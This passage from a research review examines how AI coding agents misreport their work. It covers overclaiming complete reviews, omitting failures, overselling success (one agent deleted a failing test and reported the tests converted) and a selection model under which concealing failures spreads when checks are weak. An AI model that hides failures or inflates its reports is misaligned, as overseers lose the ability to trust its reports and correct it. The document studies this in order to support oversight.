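Among the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair index was 0, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index. Reports did not generally fit the plan better than the log, but repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In a regression, an increase in divergence from 0 to 1 was associated with a 0.77 increase in repair. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back towards the plan.

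Some of this correlation is probably built in, because the plan and the log enter both measures. If divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order. Anything the report shares with the plan, it then also shares with the log, so repair can't be positive. More generally, the number of planned steps without a match in the log is Div × |*P*|, and the report's fit to the plan can exceed its fit to the log by no more than that number of steps. It follows that

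Rep ≤ Div × |*P*| / |*R*|.

The median number of planned steps was six, and the median number of claims was four. At those values, the highest possible repair rises from 0 to 1 as divergence rises from 0 to two thirds. Repair and divergence could therefore be somewhat correlated even if the reports had no tendency to favour the plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, which lowered the slope only to 0.73, but that control does not remove the effect of the shared terms. A better test would pair each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session, then measure how much of the slope remained. Without that test, the drift towards abandoned plans is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

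### What a reader can learn from the reports

Omission and repair both give equal weight to opening a file and discovering a serious risk. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether a reader of the reports could answer questions about the work. They gave a coding agent 37 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects. Each session had four stages: investigating the problem, writing a fix, running tests and reporting the results, and assessing the remaining risk.

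After each stage, a model extracted facts about matters such as failures, decisions, progress and risks from the full record, which included tool calls, outputs and the agent's reasoning. The model wrote a question and a reference answer for each fact in a sample. Xu and colleagues removed questions that a reader could fully answer from the task description or could not answer at all from the full record, which left 4,799. The same model then answered each question from different material, and a judge gave full, half or no credit. To correct for uneven sampling, Xu and colleagues weighted each question by *N*/*n*, where *N* is the number of eligible facts of its kind at that stage and *n* is the number sampled.

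| Source of the answers | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The latest report | 23.9% |
| All reports so far and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| All text visible by scrolling back through the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked directly | 93.6% |

The researchers copied the agent's session at the end of a stage and questioned the copy, which still had the original's history and reasoning. The copy scored 93.6%, so the agent could usually give the information accurately when asked but had not volunteered it.

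The questions came from a model that had read the full record, and some of them revealed what the reports left out, so asking questions may not be enough for an overseer who has read only the reports. In one session, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, found a risk affecting some custom user accounts. If a person changed their password and then visited the site from another device, the server could return an error instead of logging them out. The reports did not mention this. The model asked why the risk of that error was more extensive than the agent had first believed, which a supervisor relying on the reports would have had no reason to ask.

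The result for specific questions also doesn't show how well agents would answer an open one, such as "Did anything go wrong that you haven't told me about?" An agent might also do worse if its scaffold had replaced the early history with a shorter version.

The reports also left out information when the agent's work succeeded. Hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem in 30 of the 37 sessions. At the final stage of those sessions, the reports supported a score of 57.1%, compared with 91.9% for the full record, even though the agent had just been told to assess the remaining risk.

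Some of the information missing from the reports appeared to matter for supervision. Xu and colleagues had two models judge whether the answers to 200 questions would help a supervisor choose the next step or assess progress or risk. On the 125 scored questions that both models considered relevant, answers based on the reports scored 55.3%, compared with 91.4% for answers based on the full record. Because models judged relevance, these judgments are weaker evidence of what a human supervisor would need than human judgments would be.

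### Why mentioning an event was not enough

Two annotators examined 195 of the facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. With the sample weighted to represent the whole gap, they attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail, and 42% and 34%, respectively, to facts that the reports didn't mention at all.

In another Django session, the agent reported that it had tested its fix with a fake version of psql, a command-line program for databases. It had written two test scripts with different purposes. A reader of the reports knew that some test had taken place but could not answer the question of which scripts the agent had created and what each did.

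Xu and colleagues then ran an experiment on 99 facts of this kind. They added either another mention of the event or evidence from the record, such as a command and its output, and had three models answer the questions again. The extra mention changed the score by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 2.5). Adding evidence gave a score 18.9 points higher than adding a mention.

The extra mention probably didn't help because readers already knew from the report that something had happened. The questions were about what failed, under what conditions or with what result, and the mention didn't include those details. A developer who reads that an agent "handled a problem with exchange rates" still doesn't know that the total uses January's rates.

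The gain from evidence is harder to interpret because the researchers selected the evidence knowing the reference answer. In the quarter of cases where the evidence shared the least wording with the answer, the measured gain was 2.8 points, and the true gain may have been zero. In the quarter with the most shared wording, the measured gain was 44 points. Some of the added text more or less contained the answer. The experiment gives good reason to think readers need specifics, but it is less informative about how an agent should choose them before it knows the questions.

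The original reports could have been more informative without being longer, so lack of space was not the only cause of the gap. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports at about the same total length, and the score rose from 67.2% to 75.5% across the 129 stages they compared, out of 148 in the 37 sessions. Telling the model to focus on kinds of information that reports often lacked produced no detectable further gain. The rewriting model did, however, have the advantage of looking back over the full record.

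The 37 tasks were not a random sample, and they included fewer difficult problems than the larger set they came from. Questions that a model writes from a detailed record also tend to reward details such as exact names. But the main result doesn't depend on one model's questions. When a DeepSeek model extracted the facts, wrote and answered the questions, and graded the answers for the same sessions, the gap between the reports and the full record was 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7. On a smaller set of 12 tasks, the gap ranged from 39.0 to 49.0 points across three scaffolds.

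### Claims to have read everything

A short report doesn't mislead a reader who knows it is selective, but it can mislead a user who asked an agent to review every file and isn't told that the agent skipped some. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test built around this situation.

The five tasks are to audit a billing service for security, review a cloud infrastructure configuration, decide whether payments software is ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from its backlog. Each task contains between 100 and 519 files, which fit within the proprietary models' input limits, and no tools are broken. Smyth and colleagues asked the agent in the prompt to explain how it scoped its review. They ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1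 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

Their test of whether an agent had looked at a file was lenient. They counted a file as touched if a tool call had given the agent, or a subagent to which it had delegated part of the work, at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of untouched files and sorted the 774 incomplete runs into three groups. Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each task to measure what the agents missed.

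| What the report conveyed | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It falsely claimed a complete review | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| It did not disclose the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| It admitted the gap | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| The agent had touched every file | Not applicable | 32.4% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't disclose that the review was incomplete. By this definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

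Some claims were very inaccurate. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. By contrast, in one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said how many proofs it had read line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

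How models rank for honesty depends on whether undisclosed gaps in a review are counted along with false statements. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the 12 models, but it failed to disclose the gap in another 65.9%. When Smyth and colleagues counted both, Claude Opus 5 did best.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, so the false claim itself did not cause the misses, though many of those admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. Detection depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all of those lines, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Overclaiming is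 harmful because a user who believes the review was complete has no reason to check the remaining files.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether delegation would help by running six models in 600 sessions where the prompt prohibited subagents and 600 where it required them. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The number of misleading reports also fell, from 276 to 183, because more agents finished the work. But agents that didn't finish became less likely to admit it, with misleading reports rising from 80.7% to 93.8% of incomplete reviews.

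These rates apply to long and fairly tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also tested the tasks mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models. However, they counted a review as complete if the agent had touched every file, which favours the agents. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol saw 57% of the lines in the proofs and reported that it had read all 240, and its review still counted as complete. The judge sorted reports fairly consistently. When it repeated each decision eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of runs.

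### Oversold success in ordinary use

OverclaimBench measures how agents behave in situations designed to test them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) estimated how often serious cases occur in ordinary work. The study, from the research organisation Transluce, covered 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Zhang's central idea comes from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay about agents that aim for apparent success and give the impression that work went well even after failures the user would want to know about. Zhang used a model to look for one form of this, called overselling, which includes declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and hiding ongoing errors.

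The headline rate covers only severe cases. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, the session contained evidence of malicious intent, or the consequences were significant, such as unreviewed code going directly into production. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. The rates for a separate measure, weakening monitoring or review without permission, were 1.9% and 0.0%.

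One agent was updating a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It failed to convert one test and deleted it. In its reasoning, it noted that it had removed a failing test but that most core functionality remained intact. It then marked "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick in its summary. A developer reading that line would have no reason to suspect that a test was missing.

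### Why the rates are so different

The studies' main figures range from 0.1% to about 91%, but they measure different things. Three of the studies (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich; Zhang; Yang and colleagues) drew on SWE-chat.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | A logged action that no claim matches | 90.6% of actions in the average session |
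| Xu and colleagues | A fact that a reader can recover from the full record but not from the reports | A gap of 40.7 percentage points |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim in a report | 37.2% of 435 reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | An incomplete review with a false claim or an undisclosed gap | 54.6% of all runs, or 80.4% of incomplete ones |
| Zhang | A session with severe overselling | 1.8% in SWE-chat, 0.1% at Transluce |

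The most useful comparison is between 37.2% and 1.8%, because both figures come from the same collection of sessions. Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if a single claim was false or went beyond the evidence, even if the consequences were minor. In one of their cases, an agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten, though it had correctly created the four new ones. An error like this probably wouldn't meet Zhang's standard for severity. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 62 had only one.

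More serious errors can look just as ordinary in a report. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The system was healthy but still running the older version, without the fix. Yang and colleagues examined 339 unfaithful claims that agents acknowledged when users challenged them, and classified 69.3% as overstating what the work had achieved. Many of these overstatements appeared alongside real edits and passing tests.

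The measured rate also depends on the method of detection. Zhang designed the judge's instructions to avoid false positives in severe cases. Yang and colleagues had people annotate the reports, then tested how well models could find the same faults. When they asked GPT-6 Astra only to look for unfaithful claims (those that were false or unsupported), it found 59.7% of the ones the annotators had marked. When they gave it a checking procedure based on the types of error they had found, it caught 87.0%.

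The task also matters. In ordinary programming, a failed test or a user's next message often exposes unfinished work, while nothing in OverclaimBench forces an agent to open the remaining files. Redwood Research's essay notes that its author often gives agents difficult, hard-to-check work, which probably makes these problems more common and more visible. Transluce's own sessions had a far lower rate than SWE-chat, but they involved different users, projects and models, so the cause is unclear.

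The 37.2% figure is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to verify a particular summary, since any false claim could affect the decision. The 1.8% figure better indicates how often a session contains a flagrant or damaging case. The OverclaimBench results give more reason for caution than either figure for a long review that nobody will repeat.

All of this evidence comes from file reviews and software work, and the SWE-chat sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat their analysis outside coding, but one dataset they considered recorded only the agents' actions, not what they wrote. It is therefore unclear how often agents that book travel or handle customers' requests misreport their work.

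### Whether the agents were lying

There is strong evidence that agents omit things from their reports, and Xu and colleagues' direct questions make ignorance an unlikely explanation for much of this omission. The evidence for overclaiming is also strong, because Smyth and colleagues compared claims about reading files with records of which files the agents had opened. The evidence for lying is much weaker, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming so that it requires no judgment about intent.

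An agent may not use the facts in its history when it writes its report. A complete review normally ends by saying that the reviewer read everything, and a model might write this because it fits the document. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof, apparently describing the argument it expected instead of the one in the file. They treat this as a possible explanation, since the model might instead have noticed the fault and failed to mention it in the final review.

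The agent's report about the deleted integration test is closer to a lie. Shortly before it marked the tests as converted, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed the test. But it could have meant that it had converted the remaining tests, and it didn't state an aim to mislead in its reasoning or its summary. The example is good evidence that an agent can note a failure and still report success, but weaker evidence about why.

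Methods used to study models' reasons could help explain why an agent's report differs from its log. A researcher could copy a session just before the agent writes its report and ask the copy whether it has opened every file. If the copies usually answer no while the originals claim a complete review, the agents have access to the truth and are not reporting it. The researcher could then replay the ending with a notice that someone will compare the report with the log. If false claims became much less common, that would suggest the risk of detection affects what agents report. It would still not prove an intention to deceive, because the notice might prompt the agent to consult its history more carefully. To separate these explanations, the researcher could give other copies a reminder to consult their history, with no mention of a check.

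## User studies of people overseeing agents

A false or incomplete report does less harm if the reader notices the problem, so studies of oversight measure accuracy, meaning how often people judge an agent's work correctly. They also measure confidence, time and workload, any of which can improve while accuracy stays the same. An agent's account that makes people more confident but no better at catching errors leaves them worse off, because they have less reason to check further.

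### What developers check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 16 of whom used agents for work several times a week. Much of their oversight took place before the agent started, when they wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with the agent and divided large tasks into small ones. They rarely monitored the agent while it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They relied on shortcuts to check the finished work. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and one said of its intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does in between". Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd.

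An agent's plan is weak evidence of what the agent did. In the SWE-chat sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. These departures are also weak evidence that something went wrong, because an agent may abandon a step when it finds a better one, and departures did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than a person can review. The developers also varied how closely they reviewed code, with one approving every line that would become part of a larger system and another letting agents "run wild" on prototypes. Interviews like these can show which checks people use and why, but not how many errors the checks miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and they mostly gave agents small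 tasks, so their habits may not carry over to agents that work alone for hours.

Attention can also fall during a single task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that processed Excel files. All four concentrated while planning. When the agent began producing code and commentary, two looked away from the laptop, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end, they mainly checked whether the Excel file looked right. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

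Catalan and colleagues suggest that the volume of text overwhelmed the engineers. The study had four people, one task and no comparison group, so it can't rule out that the engineers were bored or reasonably decided to check only the result. A supervisor can also safely forget the number of functions.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. The users doubted the agents' summaries, which often described actions without evidence that anyone could check, and preferred a record of observable actions. It would take an experiment to establish whether they would read such a record or catch more errors with it.

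### Trust calibration

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich apply to agents, gives a standard for judging such evidence. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People accept a system's errors when they trust it too much and redo its good work when they trust it too little. To calibrate their trust, they need accurate information about how well the system performs, how it works and what it is for.

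Information helps with this only if it differs between good and bad work. Suppose a developer knows that an agent completes 80% of a certain kind of task correctly, so the odds that a given result is correct are 4 to 1. The agent then reports that everything works. The new odds are

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | correct work) / P(report | faulty work).

If an agent's work is correct 80% of the time, the odds that a given task is correct are 4 to 1. If the agent writes a particular report after 95% of correct tasks and 20% of faulty ones, that report raises the odds to 4 × 0.95/0.20 = 19 to 1, or a 95% chance that the work is correct. If it writes the report after 95% of both, the odds stay at 4 to 1. The wording is the same in both cases, so a developer who mistakes the second for the first will be 95% sure of work that is correct 80% of the time.

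The designer of a conventional display, such as a warning light connected to a pressure sensor, decides what the display means and can test how it behaves when the machine fails. Operators can then learn how far to rely on it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that theories of trust calibration assumed a display of this kind, designed to be checkable.

An agent's self-report comes from the same model that did the work. If the model misunderstands the task, it may do the wrong thing and then describe it as a success, so the report is most likely to be wrong when the work is. The report's reliability can also change with the task or the model version, which makes it harder for overseers to learn from experience when to trust it. A lack of detail is a weak sign of trouble, because the reports in SWE-chat usually had little detail even when the work went well.

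### Whether a better display helps people notice errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants oversaw Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its display combines self-reports (descriptions of its steps and periodic summaries) with screenshots, which the agent did not compose.

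In the first study, people used the agent for three set tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and the agent's answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log listed three items as added to a restaurant order. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

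The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's finished work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants took an average of 525 seconds per answer with the checklist and 390 with each of the other formats. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of these differences.

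For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the original display and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
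| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. Participants rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. Based on the paper's averages, they caught no more wrong answers with the new display. They did catch errors faster, although several still found the amount of material overwhelming.

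The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubts gave them some indication of when to look again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The researchers added these marks by hand, following the agent's account, so when the agent wrongly described a requirement as met, the display showed a check mark that made the claim look independently verified.

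The sample is too small to rule out an effect of the display on accuracy. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of errors caught runs from about 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. The rise in misplaced confidence is based on 11 judgements with each display, so its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Participants could also use the browser to repeat the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the displays.

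### Finding the cause of a known failure

Displays look more useful when people already know that something went wrong. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built DiLLS, a tool for diagnosing systems in which several agents work together. It questions the agents in ordinary language about their plans and progress, then arranges the results in layers above the detailed log. Twelve developers of such systems each examined two runs that had produced wrong answers, one with DiLLS and one with the log alone, with 20 minutes for each.

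Participants identified an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 without it, and they reported a lower workload with DiLLS. Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so the larger number may include false diagnoses, and it is unknown whether the higher confidence was justified. All three people who examined the same run agreed on 58% of the failures found with DiLLS and 20% of those found with the log. Agreement may have been higher because the diagnoses were better, or because participants followed the same labels, since DiLLS marks steps as failed.

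In one case, an agent's false self-report helped a participant find a fault in how the agents judged progress, which led to a proposed fix. The agents described a revised plan as making progress, but the participant could compare this claim with the log and saw that the agents had only found the same web address again.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, cautions that the DiLLS experiment doesn't establish any long-term effect on how people maintain agents. The survey also describes an eight-person study of another tool, XAgen, that measured understanding, helpfulness and satisfaction only by asking participants. XAgen's designers left correction accuracy and investigation time for future work. Such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, given the confidence results in the Magentic-UI experiment.

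Yan and colleagues provide better evidence that a display can improve accuracy. After their interviews, they built VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's recorded actions, code changes and outcomes into an interactive diagram. In a controlled study, people understood the agent's work and diagnosed errors better with the diagram than with conventional logs.

The difference between diagnosing a known failure and detecting an unknown one may explain why DiLLS and VibeTrace look more successful than the Magentic-UI checklist. A summary can help someone who knows that a run failed decide where to start, but someone who doesn't know may take a tidy summary as a reason to stop looking. Ge and colleagues describe a case at Anthropic where logging helped diagnose a problem that users had already noticed. Users complained that a research agent was missing information that was easy to find, and the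 developers couldn't tell why until they added detailed execution logging. No experiment has yet tested the same display on both kinds of task, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Confidence when nothing looks wrong

The largest of these experiments, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), directly tested whether people detect defects in an agent's code, but it did not vary the logs or summaries. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

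Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. Some of that extra time must have gone into the repair, so the comparison doesn't show that slower reading would have caught more defects.

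In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond what the study required. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and two more fixes came about in other ways. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, came from generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In a billing task, for instance, the program ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have shown this, but rerunning the example might not.

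Halfway through the study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although some of this gain may reflect practice. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

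A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### The case for short reports and the case against

The best argument for a short self-report is that people will read it. The engineers in Catalan's study ignored much of the agent's running commentary, and reading every entry in a long log would use up much of the time that delegation saves. Wang and colleagues also note in their survey of agent logs that more detail isn't always better evidence.

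A short report can also show overseers what to check. In the billing task, the sentence "I have not tested refunds" would have helped them more than a page of commands. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other formats made the result seem more reliable than it was.

The argument against relying on agents' logs is that the agent chooses what the overseer sees, and the overseer may accept a plausible account instead of checking the work. Even an accurate account can draw attention away from the work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites, with the agent's written plan shown beside a live view of its actions. They had to divide their attention between the two and focused on interpreting the agent's behaviour, which made them more likely to miss manipulative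 features of the websites.

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. If so, people who only read summaries may gradually become worse at recognising bad ones, an effect that hour-long experiments can't test.

On present evidence, a short report is most useful when it states what the agent did not do or could not verify, and when a reader can go straight from each claim to the evidence for it. A report that only describes a sensible process and a successful result may do more harm than good, because people in these studies used both as reasons to stop checking.

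A direct test would give groups of people the same finished work, either alone or with a short self-report, the execution log, or both. Some of the self-reports would be false. Researchers would count the errors people caught and the correct work they rejected, and record confidence, time and workload separately. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, they would need about 170 judgements of faulty work in each group, compared with 24 in the Magentic-UI experiment. They would probably need more if each person judged several cases.

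## Theory of how selection separates a report from the facts

In these user studies, people judged reports from agents that did not change. When developers repeatedly select or train agents, the agents' reporting habits can change in a direction that depends on how a report affects the score.

If a report has no effect on an agent's score, selection does not keep it accurate, so it changes by chance and through the biases of the process that produces new agents. If an agent scores higher when its report looks good, selection favours reports that look good, whether or not they are true. If the next version of the agent uses the report to improve, selection favours reports that help it improve. These reports need to inform only the next version, which may get more from a list of file names and error codes than from a clear paragraph.

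All three processes can affect a single session. Suppose a grader scores the closing summary of the revenue session, the agent's next version reads its note about the timeout, and nobody reads its chain of thought. Selection would then favour a summary that looks good and a note that is useful. The chain of thought would drift, unless changes in the other texts carried over to it.

### The Price equation

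Biologists use the Price equation to separate the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population. Frank (2012) derives it from definitions alone in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. For each agent *i*, let *z*ᵢ be the trait of interest, such as the share of its failures that it hides. Let *q*ᵢ be the agent's share of the population and *w*ᵢ its fitness, which measures how many new agents descend from it. If *w̄* is the average fitness, the agent's descendants make up a share *q*ᵢ′ = *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *w̄* of the next generation. Let Δ*z*ᵢ be the average change in the trait from the agent to those descendants.

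The change in the population's average is then the sum of two parts. One is Σ(*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ, which arises because some agents leave more descendants than others. The other is Σ*q*ᵢ′Δ*z*ᵢ, which arises because descendants differ from their parents. In statistical notation,

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

The selection term is the covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), which is positive if agents that hide more failures tend to leave more descendants. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average change from parent to descendant, with more weight on parents that have more descendants. It covers every other source of change, including mutation.

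The selection term depends on association, so a reporting habit can spread without affecting the score. If the best programmer in a small population of agents happens to write one-line reports, that habit will spread along with its programming skill.

The second term matters more than usual when a language model writes the mutations, because the model tends to produce some changes more often than others. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A standard method that replaces part of a program with randomly generated code did not converge in this way.

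The programs only steered a simulated agent around a grid, so this is indirect evidence about self-reports. But Gurkan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models repeatedly rewrote texts, and properties such as positivity moved towards stable levels. A report that nobody scores may therefore drift towards the way the model usually writes.

Even a weak bias in rewriting adds up. Suppose that 1% of agents hide failures and that hiding them has no effect on the score. If rewriting turns 2% of honest agents into concealers each generation and never does the reverse, concealers will make up half the population after about 34 generations, even though the selection term is zero throughout.

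Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. One group compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank accepts that the equation is true by definition, but argues that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal hidden relations. The equation can't forecast many generations ahead unless someone adds assumptions about fitness and inheritance, and the accuracy of any forecast depends on those assumptions.

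The same reasoning applies to training a single model. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a general formula that covers both natural selection and gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's parameters:

Δ*θ* = **M***f* + *b* + *ξ*.

Here *θ* is the parameters and *f* is the slope of performance with respect to them. **M** rescales the step, *b* covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and *ξ* is random noise. In a population, **M** is the variation among its members. A reward for good-looking reports can therefore change one model's habits much as it changes a population, even though nobody copies or discards any agents.

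### How concealment spreads

Suppose a population contains honest agents and concealers, and both pass 60% of their tasks. Honest agents report all their failures. Concealers report 70% of their failures as successes, so they report a success rate of 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 88%. The score is the average of the true success rate, as measured by tests, and the reported success rate. An honest agent scores (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60, and a concealer scores (0.60 + 0.88)/2 = 0.74.

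If agents leave exact copies of themselves in proportion to their scores, the ratio of concealers to honest agents grows by a factor of 0.74/0.60, or about 1.23, in each generation. If concealers start at 1% of the population, this ratio must grow 99-fold for them to reach half, which takes about 22 generations.

| Generation | Concealers | Average reported success | True success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
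| 0 | 1.0% | 60.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 62.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 40.1% | 71.2% | 60% |
| 30 | 84.5% | 83.7% | 60% |
| 40 | 97.8% | 87.4% | 60% |

A developer who followed only the average report or the average score would see steady progress, although no agent had become better at its tasks. The change is also hard to notice early. If *q* is the share of concealers, the selection term in the Price equation is *q*(1 − *q*)(0.74 − 0.60)/*w̄*, which is 0.2 percentage points in the first generation and 5.2 points once concealers make up half the population. A developer who inspected 50 randomly chosen agents at the start would have about a 60% chance of finding no concealers.

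Selection can also favor agents that conceal failures over more capable honest ones. An honest agent would have to pass 74% of its tasks to match a concealer that passes 60%. If honest agents passed 70%, concealers would still replace them, and true success would fall by 10 percentage points while reported success rose by 18.

How fast concealers spread depends on how selection works. If reported success counts for a tenth of the score instead of half, concealers take about 101 generations to reach half the population. If the developer keeps only the top-scoring half of the agents and makes two copies of each, concealers take about six generations, provided that they always outscore honest agents.

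### What makes concealment a losing strategy

Now suppose that a check finds each concealed failure with probability *p* and that the agent then loses *k* points, where a task that succeeds and is reported as a success earns one point. Hiding a failure gains half a point, because reported success has half the weight, and costs *pk* points on average. A concealer's average score per task becomes

0.60 + 0.28 × (0.5 − *pk*).

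This is lower than the honest agent's 0.60 when *pk* is greater than 0.5. The penalty therefore has to exceed one point if the check finds half of the concealed failures, and five points if it finds one in ten. The number of failures an agent hides affects how fast concealment spreads or disappears, but not which of the two happens.

The condition applies separately to each kind of failure. Suppose the penalty is two points and the check catches 90% of invented test results but only 5% of unmentioned timeouts. Inventing a test result loses an agent 1.8 points on average, so selection will work against it. Leaving out a timeout loses 0.1 points on average but gains 0.5, so it will spread. If the developer measured honesty by the number of violations the check caught, the agents could seem to be getting more honest while their reports left out more.

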